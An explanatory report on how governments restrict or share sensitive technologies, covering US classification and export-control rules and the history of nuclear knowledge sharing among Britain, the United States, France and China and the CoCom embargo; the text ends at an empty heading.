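# How governments classify sensitive technologies for restriction or sharing with allies

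## What governments decide when they classify a technology

Governments restrict the spread of technologies that another state or a terrorist group could use to do serious harm. They have restricted nuclear weapons designs, missile engines, machine tools, encryption software and advanced computer chips, and in 2026 they added the most capable AI models. The modern practice began with the atomic bomb project of the Second World War and grew during the Cold War, when the United States and its allies ran a common embargo on the Soviet bloc. Governments seldom withhold a restricted technology from everyone else. They may keep a technology at home, share it with a few allies, sell it under licence or let anyone have it, and most of the argument is about which treatment suits which technology.

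Officials use the word "classify" for two different acts. One is marking information as secret, so that only people with official clearance may see it. The other is placing an item on a control list, a published list of goods, software and know-how that need government permission to export. Unlike secret information, an item on a control list may be sold openly at home, with its specifications in a public catalogue. The owner needs permission only to send it abroad or transfer it to foreigners.

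### Marking information secret

In the United States, Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in 2009, sets the rules for classifying information. The order, available on the Obama White House's *21st Century Government* page, defines three levels by the damage to national security that an official can reasonably expect disclosure to cause. Information is Confidential if the official expects damage, Secret if the official expects serious damage, and Top Secret if the official expects "exceptionally grave" damage. The official must be able to identify or describe the damage. But the order has no measure for distinguishing serious damage from exceptionally grave damage, so two careful people could classify the same document at different levels.

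Several conditions limit the power to classify. Only the president, the vice-president and designated officials may make the original decision. The information must fall into one of eight categories, including weapons systems, intelligence sources and technological matters relating to national security. An official who has significant doubt about whether to classify information must leave it unclassified, and one who is in doubt about the level must choose the lower one. Nobody may classify information to hide a mistake or restrain competition, or classify basic research that has no clear link to national security. Classification also expires, by default after ten years. More sensitive material can stay classified for up to 25 years, and the identities of human sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction can stay classified for longer.

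Ownership is the most important condition for classifying technology. The information must belong to the government, come from work done by or for it, or be under its control. The order does not cover a chip that a private company designs with its own money, however dangerous it might be in the wrong hands. Nuclear weapons design is the main exception, because a separate law makes it Restricted Data, which is secret from the moment it is created. To restrict most commercial technology, officials have to use the export rules.

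### Placing an item on a control list

Control lists describe products by properties that someone can check, because exporters have to be able to work out whether their products are listed. The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025), a typical example, has a military list and a list of dual-use items, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. The dual-use list has ten categories, numbered 0 to 9, from nuclear materials through electronics and computers to aerospace. The first military entry covers firearms by calibre. Notes to the entry exclude bayonets, reproductions of pre-1890 rifles and handguns for tranquillising animals, so that a maker of veterinary dart guns, for example, isn't treated as an arms exporter.

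Many entries come from agreements among supplier states, and a letter beneath each one shows which agreement it came from. A stands for the Australia Group, which deals with chemical and biological weapons; M for the Missile Technology Control Regime; N or T for the Nuclear Suppliers Group; and W for the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use items. Wassenaar has its own criteria for selecting the items it covers.

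Know-how is harder to list than hardware. Britain defines "technology" as the specific information necessary to develop, produce or use a product, in forms such as blueprints, formulae, algorithms and source code. Where an entry covers only "required" technology, the control applies only to the part of that information "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled level of performance. For example, if a machine tool is listed because of its accuracy, instructions for achieving that accuracy would need a licence, but instructions for painting the casing would not.

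### One shipment, step by step

The terms of the American licensing system are central to the disputes of the 2020s over chips and AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs the system under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS's *Steps for Using the EAR* lists five facts that determine an exporter's obligations: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do, such as financing or forwarding freight for a weapons project.

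The exporter first checks that Commerce is the right agency. The State Department handles weapons, for instance, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission handles reactor equipment. The exporter then classifies the item by finding its entry on the Commerce Control List and noting the entry's five-character code. Companies do this themselves and are responsible for their mistakes, though BIS must supply a classification to anyone who requests one. An item under BIS authority with no entry gets the label EAR99. BIS says these items are often low-technology consumer goods, many of which need no licence.

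BIS's *Using the CCL and the Country Chart* illustrates the next steps with a hypothetical export to Chad of an item worth $10,000. The exporter finds the item in paragraph a of a sample entry, 2A000, which lists national security, nuclear non-proliferation and anti-terrorism as reasons for control. The nuclear reason applies only to paragraph b, so the exporter can ignore it. The exporter then checks the Country Chart, a grid of countries against reasons for control. Chad has an X in the relevant national security column but none under anti-terrorism. A single X is enough to require a licence unless an exception applies.

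The sample entry lists two exceptions to the licence requirement. The first covers shipments worth up to $5,000, and this item costs more than that. The second covers shipments to a designated group of countries, and the exporter has to check whether the sale meets its conditions. If it doesn't, the exporter has to apply for a licence, and officials decide whether to grant it.

All of this is provisional until the exporter has checked the buyer and the use. The regulations contain ten "general prohibitions", and the list and chart deal only with the first three. The other seven cover matters such as embargoed countries, people under denial orders and forbidden end uses. They apply to everything under BIS authority, including EAR99 goods, and licence exceptions generally do not override them. Howard University's *Export Control Decision Tree* (2026), a copy of the official flow chart, shows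 four possible outcomes: the item is outside the regulations, it needs no licence, it can be exported under an exception, or the exporter must apply for a licence.

### Controls beyond the first shipment

Because know-how can reach a foreign state without anything leaving the country, US rules treat the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. In an example from New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export*, an engineer in the United States who passes infrared camera technology to a Chinese national may be treated as having transferred it to China. A conversation or a look at the equipment can count as a release. In its *Deemed Export FAQs*, which date from before 2013, BIS defended the rule by arguing that nothing discloses design know-how more effectively than working side by side in a laboratory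 or on a factory floor. BIS goes by the person's latest citizenship or permanent residence, so it treats an Indian engineer who has become a permanent resident of Britain as British. The rule does not cover holders of US green cards or fundamental research whose results scientists are free to publish. According to Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports*, most university research involves no deemed export.

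An end-use control requires a licence because of what an item will be used for, or who will use it, even if the item would otherwise need none. A seller may be free to export an ordinary pump to a waterworks but need a licence if it knows the pump is going to a missile plant. The BIS FAQs discuss an Indian national who wants to join an American firm's training programme while on sabbatical from an organisation on the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations subject to special licence requirements. The firm needs a licence even though it will discuss only technology that it could otherwise send to India without one, because BIS counts a transfer to the employee as a transfer to the employer. In 2025 BIS extended Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50 percent owned by organisations on the list, then suspended that rule for a year from 10 November (BIS 2025).

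The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods that companies make abroad with American technology or equipment, even if the goods contain no American content. Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the rule can apply when the factory, or one essential machine in it, is the product of specified American technology, provided that the goods and their destination or buyer also meet the rule's terms. A separate rule covers foreign goods that contain American content, usually once controlled content exceeds 25 percent of their value, or 10 percent for shipments to a few countries under the tightest restrictions.

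Seagate, an American maker of hard drives, broke this rule by selling to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019, and in August 2020 BIS added a licence requirement for certain goods from foreign plants that depend on American technology. BIS (2023) imposed a $300 million penalty on Seagate for supplying about 7.4 million foreign-made drives, worth some $1.1 billion, between August 2020 and September 2021, and Seagate admitted the conduct in a settlement. Only two other companies could make such drives, and both stopped selling to Huawei. Seagate became the sole supplier, so the control did not cut Huawei off from the drives during those 13 months.

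Retransfer consent is the supplier's right to approve or refuse a recipient passing the technology to a third country. An air force that buys American fighters must get US approval before giving them to a neighbouring country. US re-export rules give the government similar control over dual-use items. American-origin items stay under BIS authority wherever they are, so a German company that sells an American machine to a buyer in a third country has to make much the same checks as the original exporter. Even a change of user or purpose within Germany counts as a transfer and may need permission.

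### Four possible outcomes

A government can use these tools to reach four broad outcomes. It can keep the technology under exclusive national control, through secrecy or by refusing licences. It can share the technology with named partners, usually with conditions on how they protect it and whether they can pass it on. It can allow licensed sale, case by case or under standing exceptions like those in the Chad example. Or it can leave the technology open to anyone.

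Sharing creates duties on both sides. When an ally supplies secret information, American officials must protect it at least as strictly as the ally requires, and they presume that leaking it would cause damage. A "trusted partner" is a company, agency or country cleared to use a restricted technology before the public can, or when the public can't use it at all. Partners can therefore be domestic. An executive order of June 2026 encourages AI developers to give the US government and certain operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access to advanced models before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

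The owner of a technology often decides whether to release it openly. Once someone posts unclassified software or technology on a public website with no limits on redistribution, it counts as published, and the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) no longer controls its export. The exceptions are some encryption software and certain files for making guns. Research can come under the controls because a company decides to keep it proprietary.

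A government can easily share a technology it has withheld, but it may have no way to recover one it has already shared. Under the 2009 secrecy order, for example, an agency may reclassify information it has declassified and released only if, among other conditions, it can reasonably recover the information. A government can also treat parts of a single technology differently, as when it sells an aircraft but keeps the source code of its radar.

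### The questions behind the choice

Governments faced much the same questions over the atomic bomb, Cold War computers and AI chips, and a good answer to one question can conflict with a good answer to another.

Officials estimate how much harm a capability could do. They express the estimate in words when they set a secrecy level and in technical limits when they write a control-list entry, but both require guessing what someone else would do with the technology. Information that is harmless in separate pieces may be harmful when combined, so the secrecy order allows officials to classify a compilation of facts that are individually unclassified.

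When classifying a technology, governments consider who else has it. If the target country can get a comparable item from a source outside the controls, a condition known as foreign availability, a restriction may reduce the seller's sales and change little else. If nobody else has the technology yet, governments consider how many years a rival would need to catch up.

Governments have to decide whether they can specify a technology precisely and enforce a restriction on it. This is easier for a machine tool, whose accuracy can be measured, than for a research team's skill, which has no unit. They also have to decide where to set the threshold and consider how soon ordinary products would cross it. Officials sometimes have to act before they have a definition. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), for example, keeps a temporary series of codes for items that it controls while it works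 out whether they need a permanent entry.

Before sharing a technology, governments consider whether the partner could protect it. The partner's goodwill does little to protect it if its laboratories leak or its laws let companies resell it. For some applications to share technology with foreign staff, BIS looks for a plan that covers physical security, information security, personnel screening and training. Governments also consider whether the partner would apply the same restrictions to everyone else. BIS relaxes its rule on American content for certain chipmaking equipment if the country that first exported the equipment has put it on its own control list. Japan added equipment of this kind to its list in 2023, and the Netherlands did so in 2024.

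Governments weigh what they would lose by withholding a technology. Exporters lose sales and the research money those sales would have brought in. An ally that is refused may build its own version or buy a competitor's, and the supplier then loses its say over where the technology goes next. Secrecy also hinders research at home, since scientists cannot build on results they are not allowed to see. The opening paragraph of Obama's order acknowledges that the nation's "progress depends on the free flow of information".

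## Sharing nuclear weapons knowledge among allies, 1940 to today

Britain and the United States began sharing atomic research in 1940, pooled it in 1943 and mostly stopped in 1946. They started again in 1958, after Britain had built its own atomic and hydrogen bombs, and they still exchange weapons designs. The United States has also helped France, secretly and to a lesser extent. The Soviet Union helped China for a few years and then withdrew.

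### Britain's offer to the United States

In September 1940, while Britain was under air attack and the United States was still neutral, the British scientist Henry Tizard led a mission to America to hand over military secrets. British factories were too busy to exploit some of the country's best inventions, and the government hoped American factories could. The most valuable invention was the cavity magnetron, which generates powerful short-wave radio pulses and made it possible to fit good radar sets into aircraft. Tizard had helped persuade Churchill to give it away without conditions.

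The physicist John Cockcroft, a member of the mission, also told American scientists about Britain's work on an atomic bomb. Earlier that year two refugee physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, had calculated that 1 to 10 kilograms of pure uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb. Other physicists had assumed it would take tons. Britain was ahead, so most of the information went from Britain to the United States.

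In October 1941 President Franklin Roosevelt suggested to Churchill that the United States and Britain coordinate their projects or even run them jointly. Churchill took about two months to reply, and British officials, who worried about American security, kept their project separate. The Soviet Union had already penetrated the British project through John Cairncross, a spy who had given Moscow a copy of the report on whether a bomb was feasible.

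Then the United States entered the war and spent sums that Britain couldn't match. By early 1943 American officials were withholding much of their work from the British, arguing that Britain could not use it in time to affect the war. The British now wanted a joint project but had much less to offer in return.

### The Quebec Agreement

Roosevelt and Churchill restored the exchange of nuclear knowledge between the United States and Britain on 19 August 1943. Atomic Archive's *Quebec Agreement* (1943) opens with the reason for pooling their work, which was that building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would be "an improvident use of war resources".

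In the first three clauses, both governments promised not to use the bomb against each other, not to use it against anyone else without the other's consent, and not to pass information about it to a third party unless both agreed. The third promise was a form of retransfer consent in which each side needed the other's permission. In the fourth clause, Churchill gave up any claim to post-war industrial or commercial benefits beyond what the American president considered fair. The United States was paying for most of the plants, and Britain made this concession to get back into the project.

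The fifth clause of the 1943 Quebec Agreement created a Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian to agree the programme of work and allocate scarce materials. It also set rules for exchanging information, which became stricter as the work came closer to production. Committee members and their immediate technical advisers could discuss everything. Scientists doing research could exchange ideas fully, but only with people working on the same part of the project. The committee had to approve each arrangement for sharing information about the design and operation of large plants, based on whether it would help finish the bomb sooner.

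The promises to seek consent had some practical effect. Britain consented in July 1945 to the use of the bomb against Japan, and James Chadwick, who led the British scientists on the American project, cleared the official American history of the bomb before its release.

It was much less clear whether the sharing would continue after the war. Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944) records that in September 1944 the two leaders agreed that "full collaboration" for military and commercial purposes should continue after Japan's defeat unless both chose to end it. ("Tube Alloys" was the British code name for the project.) But this was a private understanding between Roosevelt and Churchill. Roosevelt died the following April, and Churchill lost office in July.

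### Sorting the secrets

The Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, treated all its information as secret from the start. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, project officials gave little thought to the principles of secrecy until they had to decide what to release.

They did so first for the Smyth Report, the official history that Chadwick cleared, which the US government published days after the bombing of Nagasaki. Its author, the physicist Henry Smyth, and the scientific adviser Richard Tolman drew up three pairs of tests, and an item had to pass at least one test in each pair:

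- It was important for understanding the project, or it was of real scientific interest and likely to help American scientists.
- Competent scientists already knew it, or they could guess it once they knew that the project had succeeded.
- It had no real bearing on making bombs, or a small group could discover it within a year in a well-equipped college laboratory.

The rules defined a small group as 15 people, no more than five of them senior scientists. This is an unusually concrete way to rank a secret. It estimates how much work a rival would need to do to discover the same thing independently, which is the most work that secrecy can add for the rival.

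In November 1945 General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, asked Tolman to lead a committee on what else to release. Its members included J. Robert Oppenheimer and Ernest Lawrence, and it delivered its first report within about two weeks. The committee did not believe that concealing scientific information could improve American security in the long term. It accepted that close control probably made sense if war was likely within five or ten years, but warned that such control would "weaken us disastrously" perhaps twenty years later.

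The committee listed eight reasons for releasing information and three for withholding it. Six of the reasons for release concerned progress in science or technology, including military nuclear work. The other two were that outsiders already largely knew the information, and that they could easily get it through theory or minor experiments. The reasons for withholding were damage to military security, to the American position in international talks and to the government's patents. The committee decided that being unable to keep information secret was not in itself a proper reason to release it.

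The physicist John Manley, who later reviewed weapons documents under this system, described the committee's three classes in *Physics Today* in 1950:

| Class | Treatment | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| I | Release immediately | General-purpose instruments, fluorine chemistry, elementary reactor theory, most medical research |
| II | Release when international events allow | Nuclear properties of certain isotopes, theory and operation of production units, theories of weapon efficiency |
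| III | Keep secret until the threat of atomic war really falls | Weapon design, stockpiles, production figures, key technological achievements |

The committee put fluorine chemistry in Class I because it was important to industry. It put stockpile figures in Class III partly because it thought the president and Congress should decide when to disclose military policy.

President Harry Truman approved the proposals in March 1946. Laboratory directors chose documents for release, and expert reviewers checked them against a guide. The guide was secret, and each reviewer received only the relevant parts, because the full guide would have given a picture of the entire project. The reviewers had released about 500 documents by the end of 1946, which many outside scientists dismissed as insignificant, according to OSTI's *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*. At first the Army blocked anything the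 guide did not specifically list as releasable. Scientists objected that this left no room for judgement, and the Army gave way.

In August 1946 the senior reviewers told Groves that "the facts of nature cannot long be kept as classified information". They thought trying to keep them secret, even for a year or two, was against the national interest. That advice is easier to follow for the properties of an isotope than for the design of a plant, and Britain wanted to know about the plants.

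### Secret from creation

On 1 August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, often called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. It created the legal category of Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material (the uranium or plutonium that fuels a bomb), or using that material to generate power.

Such information was secret without any official having to classify it, unless the new Atomic Energy Commission determined that publishing it would not adversely affect "the common defense and security". Quist notes that this was an exacting standard, because almost any technical fact might help an adversary a little. The law also had no exception for people outside government, so if a physicist worked out a bomb design at home, the design would in principle have been a state secret.

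The main test of this idea came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, an American magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public literature, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government sued, and in March a federal judge temporarily barred publication, a very rare step in the United States. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter by Charles Hansen, another amateur researcher, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case and the magazine published the article. The rule survives, but no higher court ever ruled on whether the Constitution allows the government to forbid a citizen to publish a secret deduced from open sources.

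### How the exchange with Britain stopped

The McMahon Act banned exchanges with other countries on the industrial use of atomic energy until Congress was satisfied that effective international safeguards existed. When Congress passed the Act, few of its members knew about the Quebec Agreement. The American and British governments had already been in dispute for several months before the Act turned their disagreement into a legal barrier.

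In November 1945 Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation". According to *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, by Arneson, the State Department's special assistant for atomic energy, Britain then announced that it would build large reactors to produce plutonium. American officials were reluctant to help build them in a country so exposed to attack in a future war. They also worried that a new agreement would have to be registered with the United Nations, where publicity might upset talks on international control of atomic weapons.

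Clement Attlee, who had replaced Churchill, argued that Britain had given up its own atomic projects during the war and was now entitled to American help. Truman replied that "full and effective cooperation" meant basic science, and that he had never understood it to include the design and operation of plants. Both men were relying on wording from the Quebec Agreement, which had applied it to scientific research and left plants to case-by-case approval. The wording had hidden the disagreement while the two countries were fighting a common enemy.

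Attlee also complained that the Americans were happy to cooperate on raw materials, where they gained most. Uranium was Britain's best bargaining asset. Under an interim arrangement of July 1946, the two countries split new ore equally, so ore piled up in Britain while the American programme ran short. In late 1947 the United States reopened talks, chiefly to get a larger share of the ore, much of which came from the Belgian Congo.

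The result was the modus vivendi, an understanding of 7 January 1948 that replaced the Quebec Agreement and ended Britain's right to be asked before the United States used the bomb. The United States got most of the uranium, and Britain got exchanges of information in nine areas, as far as each country's laws allowed. In practice, the Americans shared less than the British wanted.

Despite these quarrels, the United States, Britain and Canada still had to coordinate how they protected the information they had produced together during the war, even when they were sharing few new secrets. Manley records that by 1950 American reviewers had held four conferences with British and Canadian scientists on controlling this information.

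### Building the bomb to get help with it

A small group of British ministers secretly decided in January 1947 to build an atomic bomb. Britain tested its first, a plutonium device with an explosive power of about 25,000 tons of TNT, off the coast of Western Australia on 3 October 1952. The government hoped the test would impress the Americans enough to restore wartime cooperation, but the following month the United States tested a hydrogen device, which left Britain several years behind again. Britain was also slow to produce atomic bombs, and had only ten in 1955 and fourteen a year later.

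In January 1950 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the bomb in both the United States and Britain, confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. His confession gave American officials who opposed sharing a strong argument that Britain couldn't protect the secrets it already had.

The British cabinet approved work on a hydrogen bomb in July 1954, and a successful test followed in November 1957. The Soviet Union had launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, a month earlier, and American leaders were newly anxious to pool scientific effort with their allies. In 1958 Congress amended the Atomic Energy Act so that the president could share weapons design information with an ally that had made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. Only Britain met this condition. The congressional committee responsible explained that an ally needed its own laboratories, factories and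 test site, and had to be able to make a variety of weapons. Theoretical knowledge and a few test explosions would not be enough.

The condition meant that an ally had to solve most of the problem alone before it could get help with the rest. It also forced Britain to duplicate expensive plants, which the Quebec Agreement had tried to avoid.

The United States could strengthen a partner without adding to the number of nuclear powers by helping only allies that could already make bombs. Those allies would gain efficiency and better designs from the exchange, whereas any other ally would gain the ability to make a bomb. A country with its own programme also has something to offer in return, and if it leaked what it was given, an adversary would learn less beyond what that country's own work could already have revealed. But the rule rewarded allies for developing nuclear weapons, which American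 officials were trying to discourage elsewhere.

### What passes under the 1958 agreement

Britain and the United States signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958, and it took effect a month later. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, called it "the Great Prize". The amended text published by the International Panel on Fissile Materials covers information, materials and equipment. The obligation to share lasts while both countries belong to a common defence arrangement and make "substantial and material contributions" to it. The supplying country must also decide that a transfer will not put its own security at unreasonable risk, so either side can decline a particular request without breaking the agreement.

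Britain gained quickly by adapting an American hydrogen bomb design and buying an American reactor for its first nuclear-powered submarine. The two countries later extended this submarine technology to Australia under the AUKUS partnership. Between 1960 and 1979, Britain also sent the United States about 5.4 tonnes of plutonium in exchange for 7.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 6.7 kilograms of tritium, a form of hydrogen used in warheads. Besides the plutonium, the United States gained a second group of experienced designers to check and challenge the work of its weapons laboratories. Civil nuclear trade runs under separate agreements with their own conditions.

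The provisions on transferring material and equipment used to expire unless the two governments renewed them, usually every ten years. In July 2024 the governments signed an amendment to extend them indefinitely. President Joe Biden sent it to Congress, and British ministers laid it before Parliament, where it would pass automatically unless either house objected by 23 October. Seven members of Parliament asked for a debate, arguing that the extension violated both countries' obligations under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *UK, U.S. Seek Indefinite Extension of Nuclear Cooperation Pact*.

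The objection is stronger on disarmament, which the treaty obliges the nuclear powers to pursue, than on sharing. The treaty forbids giving nuclear weapons to anyone, but it bans helping others to make them only when those others are non-nuclear states, and it recognises Britain as a nuclear state. The amendment took effect on 14 November 2024, according to East Carolina University's catalogue record. Parliament and Congress no longer have a regular occasion to ask whether the exchange should continue.

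### Secret help for France

France tested its first bomb in 1960 without American help. President Dwight Eisenhower had been willing to share weapons technology with the French, but the law prevented it and some of his officials opposed it. President John F. Kennedy feared that helping France would make West Germany more likely to want a bomb of its own. By 1964 the White House had a formal policy of refusing aid to the French nuclear force.

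Richard Nixon secretly reversed the policy. France asked for help with its missiles in December 1969, and Nixon agreed in principle after meeting President Georges Pompidou in February 1970. The political scientist Richard Ullman revealed the aid in *Foreign Policy* in 1989, after interviewing more than 100 former officials. In the Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*, the historian William Burr later checked Ullman's account against declassified papers. He found it essentially right, except that Ullman's sources had dated the start of the aid too late, to 1973.

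American officials then sorted the French requests much as the Tolman committee had sorted documents. In 1971 Nixon approved "minimal aid", which meant helping France make its existing missiles more reliable but not develop new ones. Defence Secretary Melvin Laird had opposed sharing star-tracker navigation because it could make French missiles accurate enough to hit Soviet weapons in their silos. In talks on safety, American officials could explain the principles of the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a warhead, but were told to withhold the details.

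In the summer of 1973 the French defence minister, Robert Galley, asked the Americans for more help, in the form of "negative guidance" on the trigger of a French warhead. French scientists would describe their plans, and the Americans would tell them whether they were on the right track. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, said, "We can say, 'That's the wrong way.'" He believed this would not need the consent of Congress, since no American would be handing over a design.

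That distinction is hard to defend on technical grounds. A team choosing between two triggers learns a great deal from hearing that one won't work, and with enough questions it could recover much of a design. White House staff also had doubts. In 1975 Helmut Sonnenfeldt, a Kissinger aide, was still telling French officials that the Atomic Energy Act was an obstacle.

The date and extent of this guidance to the French are uncertain. Burr could not find a date in the American papers, and the French archives are closed. Former French president Valéry Giscard d'Estaing mentioned the practice in his 1991 memoirs, and WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation* treats the American papers as confirming his account. Some of the guidance may have left no record. Ullman's interviewees admitted that nobody really knew what scientists told each other over lunch once they were allowed to talk.

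Ullman thought the programme had "almost certainly" broken the law, because the 1958 amendment by implication limited this kind of cooperation to Britain. The White House disagreed, citing a 1961 agreement with France on training, planning and delivery systems, as the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France* reported. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Ullman accepted that most exchanges had avoided weapons design, and much of the technology was not classified.

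Kissinger also had reasons that had little to do with deterring the Soviet Union. Relations with Western Europe were poor in 1973, and he hoped that rivalry between France and Britain over nuclear technology would help keep Europe from uniting against American policy. He planned to make Galley "drool" while giving away very little. Talks on the new requests stalled that October, when the American and French governments quarrelled over the Arab-Israeli war. In June 1975 President Gerald Ford approved further help, including help protecting missiles from nuclear attack, but ruled out supplying Restricted Data. French officials said that the earlier American advice had saved them time and money. After Ullman's article appeared, the French defence ministry confirmed the help but insisted that the French force did not depend on it.

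### Soviet aid to China

The Soviet Union offered its ally China far more than the United States had offered France, and did so before China had a bomb. It began aiding China's civil nuclear research in the mid-1950s. On 15 October 1957 it signed an agreement to help China build a complete atomic weapons industry, promising a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, equipment for enriching uranium, and sample missiles.

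Drawing on Chinese and Russian archives, Shen and Xia argue in *Between Aid and Restriction* (2012) that the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev shared nuclear technology with China to return a political favor. Mao Zedong had quickly offered support after rivals tried to remove Khrushchev in June 1957. If Shen and Xia are right, the Soviet Union made its most important decision on sharing nuclear technology with little regard to whether China would stay friendly.

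Soviet nuclear aid to China was substantial. One Chinese institute grew from about 60 nuclear physicists to a staff of 6,000 while a Soviet team was training its people. But Moscow limited what it shared. Soviet lecturers could discuss only their own part of a 1951 bomb design, and leaders refused to share a more advanced one. The missiles China received in late 1957 were a type the Soviet army had already retired. Some advisers got no instructions on what they could disclose and, afraid of punishment, repeated what the Chinese had already read in the newspapers.

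Relations between China and the Soviet Union worsened in 1958, when China shelled Jinmen, an island held by Taiwan, without consulting Moscow. The Soviet Union ended up offering nuclear protection in a crisis it hadn't expected. During the fighting, China recovered an unexploded American Sidewinder missile. Soviet officials asked to study it, but China kept it for months, and when it arrived, a crucial part of its guidance system was missing.

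Soviet officials began to delay delivery of the model bomb. They asked China to build a special storeroom, then complained that it wasn't secure enough. The model and its documents reportedly sat for months in guarded railway wagons. On 20 June 1959 the Soviet leadership approved a letter suspending the delivery, on the grounds that sending the bomb could wreck talks with the West on a nuclear test ban. By late August 1960 every Soviet specialist in the Chinese nuclear industry had gone home. Only nine of the 30 industrial projects that the Soviet Union had agreed to support were complete.

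China named its bomb project "596", after the year and month of the letter, and tested a bomb on 16 October 1964. Historians disagree about how much the project owed to Soviet help. Shen and Xia conclude that China could not have tested a bomb by 1964 without it, and that the Soviet withdrawal slowed the work but may have strengthened Mao's resolve. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* argues instead that the aid was so restricted that it hindered the program in the longer term. The Soviet Union did restrict its aid, particularly on enrichment technology, and Chinese engineers had to restart some projects from the beginning. But they now had reactors, half-built plants and thousands of trained people that they had lacked in 1954, so it is hard to accept that the aid hindered the program overall.

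### Whether refusal made allies build their own

Some evidence supports the view that the McMahon Act drove Britain to build a bomb. The American withdrawal from wartime sharing was one of the reasons for Britain's decision in January 1947 to build one. In 1949 the two governments also discussed a deal in which Britain would rely largely on American production in return for a supply of bombs. Those talks failed after Fuchs's arrest. If the United States had been more willing to share, the two governments might have reached such a deal earlier, before Britain had spent heavily on its own plants.

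Britain began its atomic programme in 1945 and announced its plutonium reactors before Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. American negotiators hesitated to share information partly because of these plans, so Britain's nuclear ambition helped cause the American refusal as well as being a response to it. Attlee asked for information so that Britain could build faster, and if Truman had supplied it, Britain would probably have had a bomb before 1952.

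British ministers also had motives that shared information could not satisfy. They feared that the United States would retreat into isolation, as it had after the First World War, and that Britain would cease to be a great power. When Churchill's government chose to develop a hydrogen bomb in 1954, it still spoke of Britain's influence "in the counsels of the world". The United States supplied bombs for British aircraft from the late 1950s, but Britain kept making its own.

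France and China fit the same pattern. The French wanted to depend less on American protection, and Mao had intended from the start to turn civil aid into a weapons programme, so neither government was likely to settle for knowledge alone. Being refused help made all three countries' programmes slower and more expensive. It also gave Britain another reason to build a working bomb, since having one might persuade the United States to let it back into the American programme.

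The bigger difference was that the United States kept more influence over its partner than the Soviet Union did. It never broke off cooperation with Britain completely, and in 1958 it could set the terms of a new exchange with a capable partner. The Soviet Union gave China most of a nuclear industry and then withdrew its help. Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy in Beijing, later called the decision to withhold the model bomb a "blunder", because it came too late to stop the Chinese and left Moscow with no leverage over them.

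## The Western embargo on the Soviet bloc, 1949 to 1994

Two governments could decide between themselves who learned what about making nuclear weapons, because so few countries knew how. But machine tools and computers had many makers, so a Soviet buyer refused by one Western country could try another. To withhold this equipment, the United States needed the cooperation of every ally that produced it. It sought that cooperation through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which met in Paris.

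Western governments relied on better weapons as a "force multiplier" because they did not want to match the Soviet bloc's armies in size, according to *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a study by the US National Academies, which advise the government on science. This strategy gave them a military reason to embargo dual-use goods as well as arms.

### A committee without a treaty

CoCom's founders agreed on its framework in November 1949, and it began work on 1 January 1950 with seven members. By 1953 it had 15, including Japan and most of NATO. It had no treaty and probably no written agreement. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), written for the US Congress, describes a gentlemen's agreement to follow rules that the members had adopted unanimously. CoCom could not punish anyone who broke them. West German officials thought it would probably collapse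 if national parliaments had to ratify it, because some members, notably France, would not acknowledge it publicly.

CoCom kept three lists. The munitions and atomic energy lists caused little argument. The committee spent most of its time on the industrial list, which covered dual-use items such as jet engines and computers. Members agreed not to sell the most sensitive industrial items to communist countries without the committee's permission. They could sell a second group up to fixed quantities, and a third group if they monitored how the buyer used the goods and reported the sale.

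Members revised the lists every few years. Before each review, American technical groups considered an item's civilian and military uses, which countries could make it, whether a buyer could substitute something else, and whether an engineer could copy it by taking it apart. Any member could propose a change, but it was adopted only if every member agreed.

The unanimity rule also applied to exceptions. A company that wanted to sell an embargoed item applied to its own government, which could take the request to CoCom's weekly meeting, where one objection was enough to stop the sale. The members approved nearly all requests. In 1977 they considered 1,087 and rejected 31, and the United States objected to 30 of those. The value of approved exceptions rose from $11 million in 1967 to $214 million in 1977.

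The United States submitted about half of the requests, despite its reputation as the strictest member. American companies led the world in computers, which made up most of the approved sales by value. The United States was also the slowest to answer other members' requests. CoCom's rules called for a decision within 18 days, with extensions, but some American officials did not know about the deadline.

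If CoCom refused a sale, a government could still go ahead by declaring the sale a matter of national interest. Members did this only about a dozen times in 30 years. More often, a government with a difficult case either never submitted it or settled it privately with other leaders, as Britain did when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China.

### Bargaining over the list

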